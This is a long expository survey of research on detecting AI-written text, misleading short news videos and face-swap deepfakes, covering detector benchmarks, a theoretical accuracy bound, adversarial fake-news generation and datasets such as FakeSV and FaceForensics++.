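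In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free public tool for recognising text like ChatGPT's. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company trained a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model. The machine texts came from various models built by OpenAI and other organisations.

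On a deliberately hard set of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, even though OpenAI had set the threshold high to limit false positives. That gives a balanced accuracy of 58.5%. If 1% of the texts checked were machine-written, fewer than 3% of the classifier's flags would be right.

OpenAI advised against using its classifier as the main basis for a decision. It described the classifier as very unreliable below 1,000 characters, which is perhaps 170 words and longer than many social media posts. The classifier also performed much worse in languages other than English. Some text gives no evidence of its origin, such as a list of the first thousand prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or a machine writes it.

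On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The withdrawal gave many people the impression that machine text can't be detected, and false accusations against students strengthened that impression. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a test in which detectors labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English students as AI-generated. OpenAI said it held back another detection tool partly because it might harm such writers.

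### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

The figures from 2023 are now a poor guide. Several groups without a detector to sell have tested the commercial ones.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 authors and on text that three models wrote on matching topics. Each model wrote once from a bare request and once after reading five passages by an author whose style it was to imitate. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used the abstracts of 642 research papers. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial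 Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite abstracts from the journal PNAS that were older than ChatGPT.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human text wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Jabarian and Imas, 1,992 passages, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues, 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
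| Nakajima and Mizuno, 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| **Machine text missed** | | | |
| Jabarian and Imas, four models, threshold 0.5 | 1–3% | 0–3% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI, bare request | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Karr and colleagues, new abstract written from the article | 3% | 15–16% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts, by model version | 6.5–80% | not tested | not tested |

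The best of these detectors almost never flag older, published human writing, and they catch nearly everything a model writes from a plain request. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found, in a smaller check, that Pangram and GPTZero flagged all of the machine texts and none of the 200 human ones. For comparison, Jabarian and Imas ran an open-source RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output, a type that had done well in 2019. It flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold. On news, its AUC was between 39% and 47%, worse than guessing.

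As a rule of thumb, if a test of n independent items turns up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For zero out of 495, that is 0.6%. The 5,000 abstracts give a tighter limit, since one false flag among them puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 0.11%.

All this human text is older writing, mostly published, unlike an editor's slush pile. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), ghostwriter Sally McGraw said that a prospective client had run her sample through several detection tools and received flags, although she had written every word. Outsiders can't check a case like hers, so nobody knows the false positive rate on writing from 2026. Karr and colleagues had the same problem with abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 15% of them, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology, but nobody knows how many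 of those authors had used a model.

Machine-written text is still hard to detect when it is short. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed 44% of the news written by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%. The rates are multiples of one ninth, so each seems to be based on nine passages.

Edited text is harder to score because it isn't clear what the right answer is. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of human abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38% for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and 80% and 49% for abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Those flags are false accusations if a university lets students polish their English this way, and the unflagged texts are misses if it doesn't. The request went further than correcting grammar, so the figures probably overstate how often a student who only fixes commas would be flagged. Still,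 *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) finds a similar problem in scientific peer review. Pangram and GPTZero also offer a "mixed" label for partly machine-written text, but using it reduces accuracy. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted low-confidence verdicts.

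Rewording also weakens detectors. The effect varies with the detector and the rewording, and in the worst published results nearly all machine text goes undetected.

### New models and old detectors

The last row of the table has the widest range. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 80% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in 2026. The miss rate did not rise steadily with the models' release dates, so the range is hard to explain just by detectors falling behind as models improve.

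To look for the cause, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own RoBERTa detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on one version's rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of further rewrites by that version. This is the weaker form of Grover's lesson, that a detector needs plenty of the generator's output. They then trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions, as a journal would have to when a new model appears. These detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

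Those two versions had changed the most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. Detectors trained on newer models also did badly on older ones. Those trained on the newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

A journal could respond by keeping a detector for every version and flagging an abstract if any of the 23 detectors flags it. That catches at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but the detectors' separate 1% error rates combine, so the journal also flags 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flags 0.8% of human abstracts but misses 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

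Pangram's makers have evidently chosen to keep false flags rare. If 1% of abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, about 91% of Pangram's flags would be correct (about 65% if its false positive rate is at the top of the confidence interval), which is much better than OpenAI's classifier. But an editor would be wrong to treat the absence of a flag as evidence of human writing. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026.

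### A ceiling on the AUC

More training data might fix detectors that have fallen behind text generators, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection also has a limit no amount of training can remove.

Let m(s) be the probability that a machine writes the text s, and h(s) the probability that a person does. The total variation distance between them is

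TV = ½ × Σ |m(s) − h(s)|,

summed over all possible texts. It is 0 if people and the machine write every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. TV is also the largest gap that any set of texts can show between the two. If TV is 0.2, one can pick a set of texts that the machine's writing falls into, say, 50% of the time and human writing 30% of the time, but one can't find a set with a wider gap.

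The proof takes a few lines. A detector with a threshold flags some set of texts. Its fake recall is the chance that machine text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the chance that human text does, so the two can't differ by more than TV:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Recall can't exceed 1 either. Now plot recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under this curve is the AUC. The best curve the inequality allows starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until recall reaches 1, and stays there. The area it leaves out is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

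AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2 this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 68%, and for TV = 0.1 it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 59.5%.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 95% |

The right-hand column is harsher. At TV = 0.5, the AUC can still seem good while the detector misses nearly half the fakes.

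The theorem is certain, but it does not determine how large TV is. To conclude that detection will fail, Sadasivan and colleagues must also assume that TV shrinks as language models improve. They call this assumption intuitive and admit that it is hard to test, because nobody can list the probability of every text. In one of their two experiments, small networks learned to imitate an artificial language with three-token sentences, and larger networks came closer to it. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's whole vocabulary into five classes and compared sequences of classes in GPT-2's output with those in real web text. The distance fell as the GPT-2 models grew. These experiments are weak support for a claim about today's models. After a chat model has learned to predict human text, companies train it further to make it helpful, and that training can leave it with a style of its own.

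The inequality also means that if a detector reaches 97% recall with 1% false positives, TV must be at least 0.96 for that kind of text. Nakajima and Mizuno got almost this result on Muse-Glimmer when they trained a detector on the model's own rewrites. They had first standardized quotation marks, dashes and similar typography so that the detector couldn't rely on them. Pangram missed 80% of the same model's rewrites, so it was performing far below the mathematical limit. On whole abstracts and passages of several hundred words, the detectors of 2026 fail mostly because they haven't been trained on the model's text, and the limit has mattered little so far.

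The limit could matter more for imitation. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that h can be the writing of one person or group and m the output of a model trained to copy them. The models in Epoch AI's test had only five passages to copy from, and the detectors' miss rate rose from under 1% to between 10% and 18%. The argument predicts a change in that direction, but the result doesn't show that TV had fallen, because a better detector might catch those passages.

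### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. The bound for TV = 0.1 applies to a detector that judges one text. Someone investigating a suspected bot has all of its posts and can combine the evidence from them.

Suppose 55% of a machine's sentences and 45% of a person's contain some feature, so that TV for a single sentence is 0.1. A detector that judges one sentence has an AUC of 55%. If it counts how many sentences from the same source have the feature, its AUC is about 76% with 25 sentences, about 92% with 100, and above 99% with 400.

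In the general case, Chakraborty and colleagues replace the TV of one text in Sadasivan's formula with the TV of a batch of n texts. This batch TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the machine and human distributions differ. The number of texts needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is that of a single text, so if better models halve the TV, an investigator needs about four times as many texts. Longer texts help for the same reason as larger batches, which fits what Ippolito and colleagues measured on GPT-2 and what OpenAI reported for its classifier.

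Their experiments are better evidence that detection improves with more text from the same source than of how much it improves. A simple word-count classifier had an AUC of 73% on single texts and 97% on pairs from the same source. If the scores followed a bell curve, adding a second independent text would raise the AUC from 73% to only about 81%, so something about how the team built the pairs or trained the classifier probably contributed to the larger gain.

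The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that the pessimistic reading ignores how much text is available. The pessimists assume that models will keep closing the gap with human writing and that the detector has only one short text. The optimists assume that some gap will remain and that the detector has several reasonably independent texts from the same source. They also have a theorem for dependent texts, but it requires more texts. Their results assume the best possible detector, which compares m(s) with h(s) directly. Nobody can compute h(s), and only the owner of a closed model can compute its m(s).

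The pessimists' argument therefore applies to a teacher with one essay, and the optimists' to a platform with a year of posts from one account. Neither applies to an account that a person and a model share, because its posts don't all come from one source.

Neither paper deals with video, so applying the bound to it is an inference, though a small one. Sadasivan and colleagues state their theorem for any two distributions, so s can be a clip, h the clips that cameras record and m the clips that a generator makes. If generated video becomes statistically close to camera footage, no detector that looks only at the clip can do well. A clip contains far more data than a paragraph, which may keep TV high for a long time, but its frames are not independent samples, since each is nearly a copy of the one before. Compression can also make detection harder, because a platform that compresses every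 upload in the same way can reduce the TV between genuine and generated clips or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it.

### Training a generator and a detector against each other

Grover's team described an adversary and a verifier, but built the generator first and the detector afterwards. A natural next step is to train the two against each other so that both improve. This idea comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

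*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) sets a fake news generator against a detector, both built from large language models. Adjusting the models' parameters after every round would take too much computation, so the framework adjusts their written instructions instead. One model revises a fake news story. Two teams of models then debate whether the story is true, with opening statements, questions and rebuttals, and another model judges. After each round, a model reads the debate and rewrites the generator's instructions. If the judge was fooled, the team arguing that the story is false receives a description of the generator's strategy.

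This detector, unlike Grover's, judges whether a story is false, regardless of who wrote it. The stories came from two standard collections, Weibo21 (Chinese social media) and GossipCop (English-language celebrity news).

The generator gained far more than the detector. Tian and colleagues ran five existing detectors on the revised stories, and the detectors' F1 on fakes fell by an average of 53.4% on the Chinese collection and 34.2% on the English one. The two that consisted only of a language model and a prompt did worst. One of them, DeepSeek V3, fell from 0.72 to 0.11 on the Chinese stories. So a large model's knowledge of the world, which might have filled the gap in Schuster's experiments, did not help much once the stories were fluent and measured in tone. ENDEF, a small detector trained on labelled news, fell only from 0.61 to 0.59 on the English stories. People's F1 on GossipCop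 also fell, from 0.62 to 0.21.

After its instructions changed, the debating detector's F1 on the revised stories rose by 7.3 points on the Chinese collection and 7.7 on the English one. Its recall, the share of fakes it caught, rose from 16.5% to 21.7% in Chinese and from 44.9% to 53.4% in English. Even these gains may overstate the improvement. In the published results the detector's accuracy equals its recall, which happens when a test contains only fakes. A detector that had simply become more likely to call any story fake would show the same gains, because the test had no genuine stories for it to mislabel.

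## FakeSV and its successors: judging whether a short news video misleads

The text detectors used only words. News on a phone usually comes with pictures, captions and sound as well, and a program can look for contradictions among them even without information about who or what wrote the text. In 2020 three researchers tried this on Grover's articles. Later work applied the idea to short news videos, but tried to judge whether an item misleads rather than whether a machine made it.

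### Comparing an article with its pictures

Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020), in *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, objected that a defender often doesn't know which generator an adversary uses, so they looked for mismatches between an article's text and its images and captions, a clue that depends less on the generator. They took *New York Times* articles from 2010 to 2018, had Grover write new versions, and kept the original photographs and captions. In one of Grover's versions, a man called Jon Vernick jumps from an ambulance, but the human-written caption names him as Yaugeni Kralkin.

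Their detector, DIDAN, looks for this kind of mismatch. BERT first turns the words of the article into lists of numbers, which DIDAN averages into one list for the whole article. Another network finds the objects in the photograph. DIDAN compares every word of the caption with every object, then summarises the picture, giving more weight to the objects the caption seems to describe. A name-finding program then checks whether the caption mentions any person, place or organisation that also appears in the article, and DIDAN records a yes or no. A small network uses all this to give each picture and its caption a score p between 0 and 1 for how likely the article is to be human-written.

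If the article has several pictures, DIDAN combines their scores:

p(article) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If an article's two pictures score 0.9 and 0.2, the article scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. One well-matched picture is enough for an article to pass, however badly the others fit, and an adversary could exploit this.

Tan and colleagues easily created mismatched training examples by pairing genuine articles with the pictures and captions of other genuine articles. DIDAN can learn from these without any machine-written text.

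| What DIDAN trained on | Accuracy on articles by Grover-Mega |
|---|---|
| Genuine articles, matched and mismatched | 64.1% |
| Genuine articles and articles by Grover-Mega | 68.8% |
| All of these | 85.6% |
| All of these, but with Grover-Large in place of Grover-Mega | 77.6% |

The accuracy in the first row is modest, since guessing gives 50%, and it drops to 54.5% without the check on names. The last row is a mild test of an unseen generator, because Grover-Large is a smaller version of the same model. The photographs also matter less than the paper's title suggests, because DIDAN mostly compares one text with another. Tan and colleagues still got 81.9% without the photographs, but accuracy fell to 56.9% without the captions.

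DIDAN still labels articles "human" or "machine", and it treats a mismatch between pictures and text as a sign of machine writing. But people also create mismatches by attaching the wrong picture to a story, which is a common way to mislead on video platforms.

### How FakeSV got its labels

In *FakeSV*, Qi, Bu and colleagues (2022) built what was then the largest collection of Chinese short videos for detecting fake news. They count a video as fake news if its content and title together describe something verifiably false. One typical example has a title about COVID-19 patients killing themselves by jumping into the sea, but a viewer commented that the video was a few years old.

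To find such videos, the researchers collected 99,970 articles from Chinese fact-checking sites, kept those containing the word "video", and condensed them into 854 descriptions of events. They used these as search terms on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and on its rival Kuaishou. Nine postgraduates then sorted 11,603 videos. They labelled a video fake if it repeated a claim that a fact-check had debunked, and real only if they could find an official news report that supported it. They set aside videos they could not verify. The finished collection has 1,827 fake videos, 1,827 real ones and 1,884 that debunk a rumour, covering 738 events.

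The real videos concern the same debunked events as the fake ones, so a program can't do well just by recognising that a topic attracts rumours. But the fakes have shorter titles and poorer picture quality, and they reuse the same footage more often. Sceptical comments such as "Fake!" appear on 18% of the fakes and 4% of the real videos.

The baseline detector, SV-FEND, uses nearly everything a viewer can see or hear:

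1. A program reads the on-screen text out of the video and joins it to the title, and BERT turns the words into lists of numbers. The researchers left speech out because only 2% of the videos needed it for a judgment, while 90% needed the on-screen text.
2. A network trained on audio does the same for the soundtrack.
3. One image network describes single frames, and another describes the motion across 16 frames at a time.
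4. BERT processes each comment, and SV-FEND averages the results with a weight of (likes + 1) / (all likes + number of comments). If three comments have 17, 0 and 0 likes, their weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.
5. BERT processes the uploader's description of the account and the platform's note on who has verified it.
6. Attention layers, which decide how much each part of one input should count in the light of another, link the text with the sound and then with the frames. A loud passage can thus draw attention to certain words. A last layer weighs the six resulting summaries against one another and produces the probability that the video is fake.

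SV-FEND was right 79.3% of the time. BERT, using only the title and on-screen text, reached 76.8%, so the other inputs together add 2.5 points. SV-FEND's accuracy fell by 3.9 points without the text, 1.3 without the pictures, 0.6 without the uploader's details, 0.4 without the sound and 0.2 without the comments. Results varied by nearly three points between the five rounds of testing, so the smaller losses may be due to chance.

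One fake video that SV-FEND missed has a title about an emergency that morning beside West Lake in Hangzhou, with special police waiting for reinforcements, but the footage shows a police drill. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that detectors need information from outside the video.

### Three ways to split the data

How well a detector does on FakeSV depends heavily on how researchers divide the videos into a training set and a test set.

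A random split is the easiest test for a detector, because copies of one clip can land in both the training and test sets. The FakeSV paper gives no score for a random split. *Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos* (Li, Chiam and colleagues, 2025) used one on FakeTT, an English collection of 1,991 TikTok videos about events covered by the fact-checking site Snopes. Its detector reached 81.7%, against 79.2% for the best earlier one. But the earlier detector's score was copied from its own paper, so the two figures don't come from the same test.

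A split by event puts all the videos about one event on the same side. A split by time trains on older videos and tests on newer ones, which seems closest to what a platform faces. One would expect it to be the hardest. Gong, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mining the Social Fabric*, list scores on FakeSV for both:

| Detector | Split by event | Split by time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 77.3% | 80.8% | +3.5 |
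| SV-FEND | 79.3% | 81.1% | +1.7 |
| ExMRD, which learns from a large model's written reasoning | 80.5% | 86.9% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not trained on FakeSV | 67.1% | 66.4% | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-OV, not trained on FakeSV | 58.1% | 57.5% | −0.6 |

The trained detectors do better on the newer videos. Qi and colleagues attribute this to recurring rumours, which mean that the test includes stories already in the training data. The last two rows support that explanation. If the newer videos were simply easier, the untrained models should do better on them too, and they don't. The amount of training data doesn't explain the result either, since the time split trains on 70% of the videos and the event split on 80%.

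So these detectors learn, in part, which stories are false. That is useful on a real platform, because false stories return. Of the 434 events in FakeSV with a debunking video, 39% had new fakes after the debunking, and some rumours come back every year around the Mid-Autumn Festival. But it doesn't help with a story that appeared an hour ago, and the score on the event split is a better guide to how a detector will handle one.

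### FakingRecipe: how someone put the clip together

FakingRecipe (2024) looks for signs of fakery in both a video's choice of material and its editing. Someone who wants to show an event that never happened has no footage of it, so they have to choose other material that looks right, then add text, music and cuts to make it fit.

A later detector that draws on it, described in *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines text with sound to capture the emotional tone, and text with pictures to capture the meaning. It also analyzes the editing by examining where the text sits on the frame and how long each piece of text, picture and sound lasts.

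On the time split, FakingRecipe reaches 84.7% and SV-FEND 81.1%. On the event split, FakingRecipe's lead almost disappears, at 79.6% against 79.3%. Its advantage seems to come largely from stories that resemble those in its training set.

Detectors can also do poorly on topics left out of their training. Guo and colleagues tested this by sorting the videos in FakeSV and FakeTT by topic. FakingRecipe was right on 87% of the military videos in FakeSV but on only 65% of the political ones, and on 56% of the political ones in FakeTT. Guo and colleagues suggest logos as one cause. In political news, a logo often means that the clip comes from an official outlet, and a detector can learn to treat it as a sign that the video is true. In health advertising, nearly every video shows a product logo, including the false ones. Their own detector, designed to rely less on such cues, was right on 77% of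 the political videos in FakeSV and 70% of those in FakeTT.

Editing style is also a doubtful clue, because the platforms give everyone the same tools. A witness who adds a caption and dramatic music to genuine footage leaves many of the same traces as a hoaxer. In one comparison on FakeSV, FakingRecipe caught 95% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 29% of the real videos. At those rates, if 1% of the checked videos were fake, about 3% of the flagged videos would be fake.

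### Reasoning, consistency and evidence

Since 2025 most new systems have used large language models for at least part of the task. Fact-R1 (2025) is one that was trained further on annotated videos to reason in words about whether a video is false. A moderator can dispute its written reasoning, but Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, measured its accuracy on FakeSV at only 76.6%, below SV-FEND's. They object that such a model can draw only on what it learned in training, which helps little when the claim concerns a new event.

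Three systems from 2026 look for something more specific.

*Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGIC³, which measures whether a video's sound, picture and text agree. The team includes all three researchers behind the debating detector. For each pair of inputs, such as text and picture, MAGIC³ takes a weighted sum of the numbers that describe them, using learned weights, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The text agreed closely with the pictures and moderately with the sound in real videos, but poorly with the pictures and closely with the sound in fakes.

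The team's explanation is that hoaxers often take someone else's footage and write a new voiceover and subtitles for it. The subtitles then match the voiceover but fit the pictures less closely. This is plausible, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because MAGIC³ learned its weights from the fake and real labels. Its scores therefore measure whichever kind of agreement separates fake videos from real ones in training.

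*CEVA* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for frames that cast doubt on a video's claim. Detectors that select the frames most similar to the title tend to pick ones that make the claim look true. CEVA takes six of those and adds six that are at least moderately related to the title but match some descriptions of the video much better than others. One test case was again a police drill at West Lake, this time posted as a real arrest. The frames closest to the title show officers subduing a man. The added frames show people filming at close range and barriers holding back onlookers. With these frames and written descriptions of them, CEVA's estimated probability that the video was fake rose from 39% to 84%.

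NVKE-CEI, the system from Luo and colleagues, searches the web. It first picks out the frames where the picture or on-screen text changes most. One copy of GPT-4o then looks for contradictions and signs of tampering inside the video. A second copy, working separately, writes search queries, has another model refine them, reads up to five results for each, and either searches again or gives a verdict. The search covers only pages from before the date of the fact-check, so the system can't look up the answer. A small trained network, called the judge, combines both copies' outputs with the video.

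| System | FakeSV | FakeTT | Points above SV-FEND in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-R1, as Luo and colleagues tested it | 76.6% | 74.4% | −4.2 and −2.7 |
| FakingRecipe, as Luo and colleagues tested it | 84.6% | 79.0% | +3.7 and +1.9 |
| NVKE-CEI (web evidence) | 85.6% | 86.6% | +4.8 and +9.5 |
| MAGIC³ (consistency) | 86.7% | 85.0% | +5.8 and +7.8 |
| CEVA (context frames) | 88.0% | 86.7% | +7.7 and +9.1 |
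| MAGIC³, with hard cases sent to a larger model | 90.9% | 89.5% | +10.1 and +12.4 |

The gains are smaller against the strongest earlier detectors. NVKE-CEI beat ExMRD by 0.7 points on FakeSV, or four videos out of 542. CEVA's 1.1-point lead over ExMRD there is uncertain. Yang and colleagues describe a split by event, but their scores for ExMRD, FakingRecipe and GPT-4o-mini exactly match those Gong and colleagues list for the split by time.

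MAGIC³, in the last row, passes the quarter of videos it rates hardest to a large multimodal model trained for this task, which scores 89.6% alone on FakeSV. Tian and colleagues report that the combination processes 18 to 27 times as many videos per second as the large model alone. That is hard to explain, because if the large model still has to process one video in four, the whole system should be at most about four times as fast.

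In NVKE-CEI's test on FakeSV, both copies of GPT-4o labeled 95 videos "real" and the trained judge overruled them, correctly in 65 cases and wrongly in 30. Those 65 are nearly a quarter of all the fakes the system caught. Luo and colleagues chose a trained judge partly because it can pick up patterns specific to a dataset, such as turns of phrase. But the explanation users receive is the reasoning from the two copies of GPT-4o, which in these 95 cases would support the opposite verdict.

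### An old flood posted as today's

Suppose someone filmed a flooded street in 2021. In 2026, on a day when heavy rain hits another town, an account reposts the clip with that town's name and the words "this morning" on the screen.

A detector of generated video should pass the clip, as it should the Alaskan glacier footage, because a camera recorded every frame.

The clip probably passes the consistency test as well, because the text mentions a flood, the pictures show one and the soundtrack has rushing water. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may do poorly when all the inputs agree on something false. CEVA might do better if some frames show a shop sign or a number plate from the wrong region. If the clip is a single shot of brown water, it resembles a fake that CEVA missed, a one-shot video of a real explosion in which someone had changed a name in the story. CEVA put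 the chance that it was fake at 27%.

NVKE-CEI would search for something like "flood", the town and the date. Reports of heavy rain there would be good evidence for the event but no evidence about the footage, and the system could easily pass the clip. If it found nothing because no outlet had yet reported from the town, it might well call the clip fake. That would be correct, but it would also call a genuine clip from the same town fake.

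An earlier dated upload is enough to expose the clip, because a video already online in 2021 can't show a flood in 2026. Finding that upload requires searching with a frame instead of words, as fact-checkers did when they traced supposed footage of the Nepal flood to a 2021 landslide in Japan. NVKE-CEI can't do this because it searches only with words.

A platform could automate part of this. To count duplicates in FakeSV, Qi and colleagues computed a perceptual hash of each video's cover image. This short code hardly changes when someone recompresses the picture. The same method could compare each new upload with the platform's archive. It fails if the original appeared on another platform or never went online. The remaining evidence then takes longer to gather: landmarks that place the street somewhere else, weather records, or a comment from someone who remembers the clip. SV-FEND can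 use such comments, but they appear only after people have watched the video.

### Whose verdict the labels record

FakeSV labels a video "fake" if a fact-checker debunked its claim and "real" if an official news report supports it. The fact-checking sites that Qi and colleagues used include police accounts, a service run by the technology company Tencent, and a platform run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator. The annotators agreed very well in a trial round, but that shows only that they matched videos to verdicts consistently. If an official account was wrong, the labels based on it are wrong too, and a detector that reproduces them perfectly will still score 100%.

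The rule also removes every video whose truth nobody could settle, and in breaking news those videos matter most. A detector that finds too little evidence may call a real video fake. Judging on its own, the evidence-seeking copy of GPT-4o in NVKE-CEI called 95 of the 238 real videos in the FakeSV test fake, and 101 of the 200 in FakeTT. One of these videos reports that a steel rod pierced a man who fell at a construction site. The search found no credible coverage, and GPT-4o treated that as a sign of fabrication. The judge corrected many of these errors, but the full system still flagged 54 of the 238 real videos as fake. A "not enough evidence" verdict would be more honest, but neither collection contains videos with that label, so a detector can't learn it from them.

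Luo and colleagues list sparse English reporting and unfamiliar local wording among the reasons a search can miss a real event. Their system also needs a different text and image model for Chinese than for English, and they trained the judge separately on each collection. A Nepali version would need its own supply of fact-checked videos.

The uploader's profile is the input most likely to cause unfairness. In FakeSV, most real videos come from verified accounts and most fakes do not. Gong and colleagues, some of whom work at Douyin's parent group, rely heavily on this difference. Their method gives a language model a description of each uploader, starting with whether the account is verified. It also groups similar uploaders and links videos through these groups and through shared events. The method raised BERT's accuracy on the event split from 77.3% to 82.9%, though the links through shared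 events may account for much of the gain.

The correlation is partly a product of the labels. If a video counts as real only when an official report backs it, many of the real videos will come from the accounts of official outlets. An account's profile can also mislead, because a person with a new account may film a real flood and a verified newspaper may repost the 2021 clip by mistake.

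## Face-swap detectors from the Deepfake Detection Challenge to DF26

Like Grover, face-swap detectors are meant to tell whether a machine made an item. Since 2019, researchers have built huge training sets for these detectors and held a contest with a million dollars in prizes. Many detectors score above 90% on familiar test data, but most do much worse on videos from other sources, and much of the later research has tried to find out why.

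### Making a face-swap, and the traces it leaves

Most face-swaps that circulated around 2019 were made with autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe using autoencoders to make face-swaps for Facebook, now Meta.

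1. A program finds the face in each frame, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and nose always land in the same place.
2. The forger trains one encoder on both people's faces, along with two decoders, one that rebuilds Ann and one that rebuilds Ben. Because the two decoders share an encoder, its numbers come to describe what any face has, such as a pose and a direction of light, and each decoder supplies one person's features.
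3. The forger runs Ann's face through the encoder and then through Ben's decoder. The result has Ben's features with Ann's pose and lighting.
4. A program pastes the new face into the original frame and smooths the join. Dolhansky's team smoothed only a narrow strip along the edge, because blending the whole area often produced an average of the two people.

Training takes about a day on one graphics processor for each pair of people.

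The pasting step can leave a seam, visible or invisible. Colour, sharpness and noise may change there because the skin inside the seam comes from a decoder and the skin outside it from a camera. Many off-the-shelf programs end the pasted area at the eyebrows, which can give the finished face two pairs of eyebrows.

Other traces are in the fine detail. A decoder enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera doesn't produce. People can rarely see these patterns, but a program can separate the broad shapes in a picture (its low frequencies) from the fine texture (its high frequencies) and search the texture for them.

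Flicker comes from swapping the face in each frame separately. If the alignment in step 1 shifts slightly from one frame to the next, the face jitters against the head. Only temporal detectors, which analyse runs of frames rather than scoring one frame at a time, can pick this up.

In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, among the face-swapping programs they compared, forgeries without a seam between face and background were harder to detect, as one would expect. Detection accuracy was 93.7% on DeepFaceLab, which redraws only the face, but 81.8% on SimSwap and 79.3% on FaceDancer, which redraw the face and the background together. The seam can't be the only useful clue, though, because accuracy on wholly synthetic faces, which also have no seam, was 91% to 96%.

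### FaceForensics++, the usual training set

Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, took 1,000 YouTube videos of people facing the camera and altered each one in four ways. DeepFakes, the autoencoder method, and FaceSwap, an older graphics program, replace the face. Face2Face and NeuralTextures keep the person's identity and change the expression. This produced 4,000 fake videos and more than 1.8 million manipulated images. The researchers also saved these at two levels of compression, since social networks compress uploaded videos.

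The accuracies below come from an earlier draft by Rössler and colleagues, written when the collection had only three methods. The human participants were 143 volunteers, mostly computer science students, who had two to six seconds to look at each image.

| | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Hand-designed statistics of fine texture | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.4% |
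| XceptionNet, whole frame | 83.5% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.4% | 97.5% | 85.5% |

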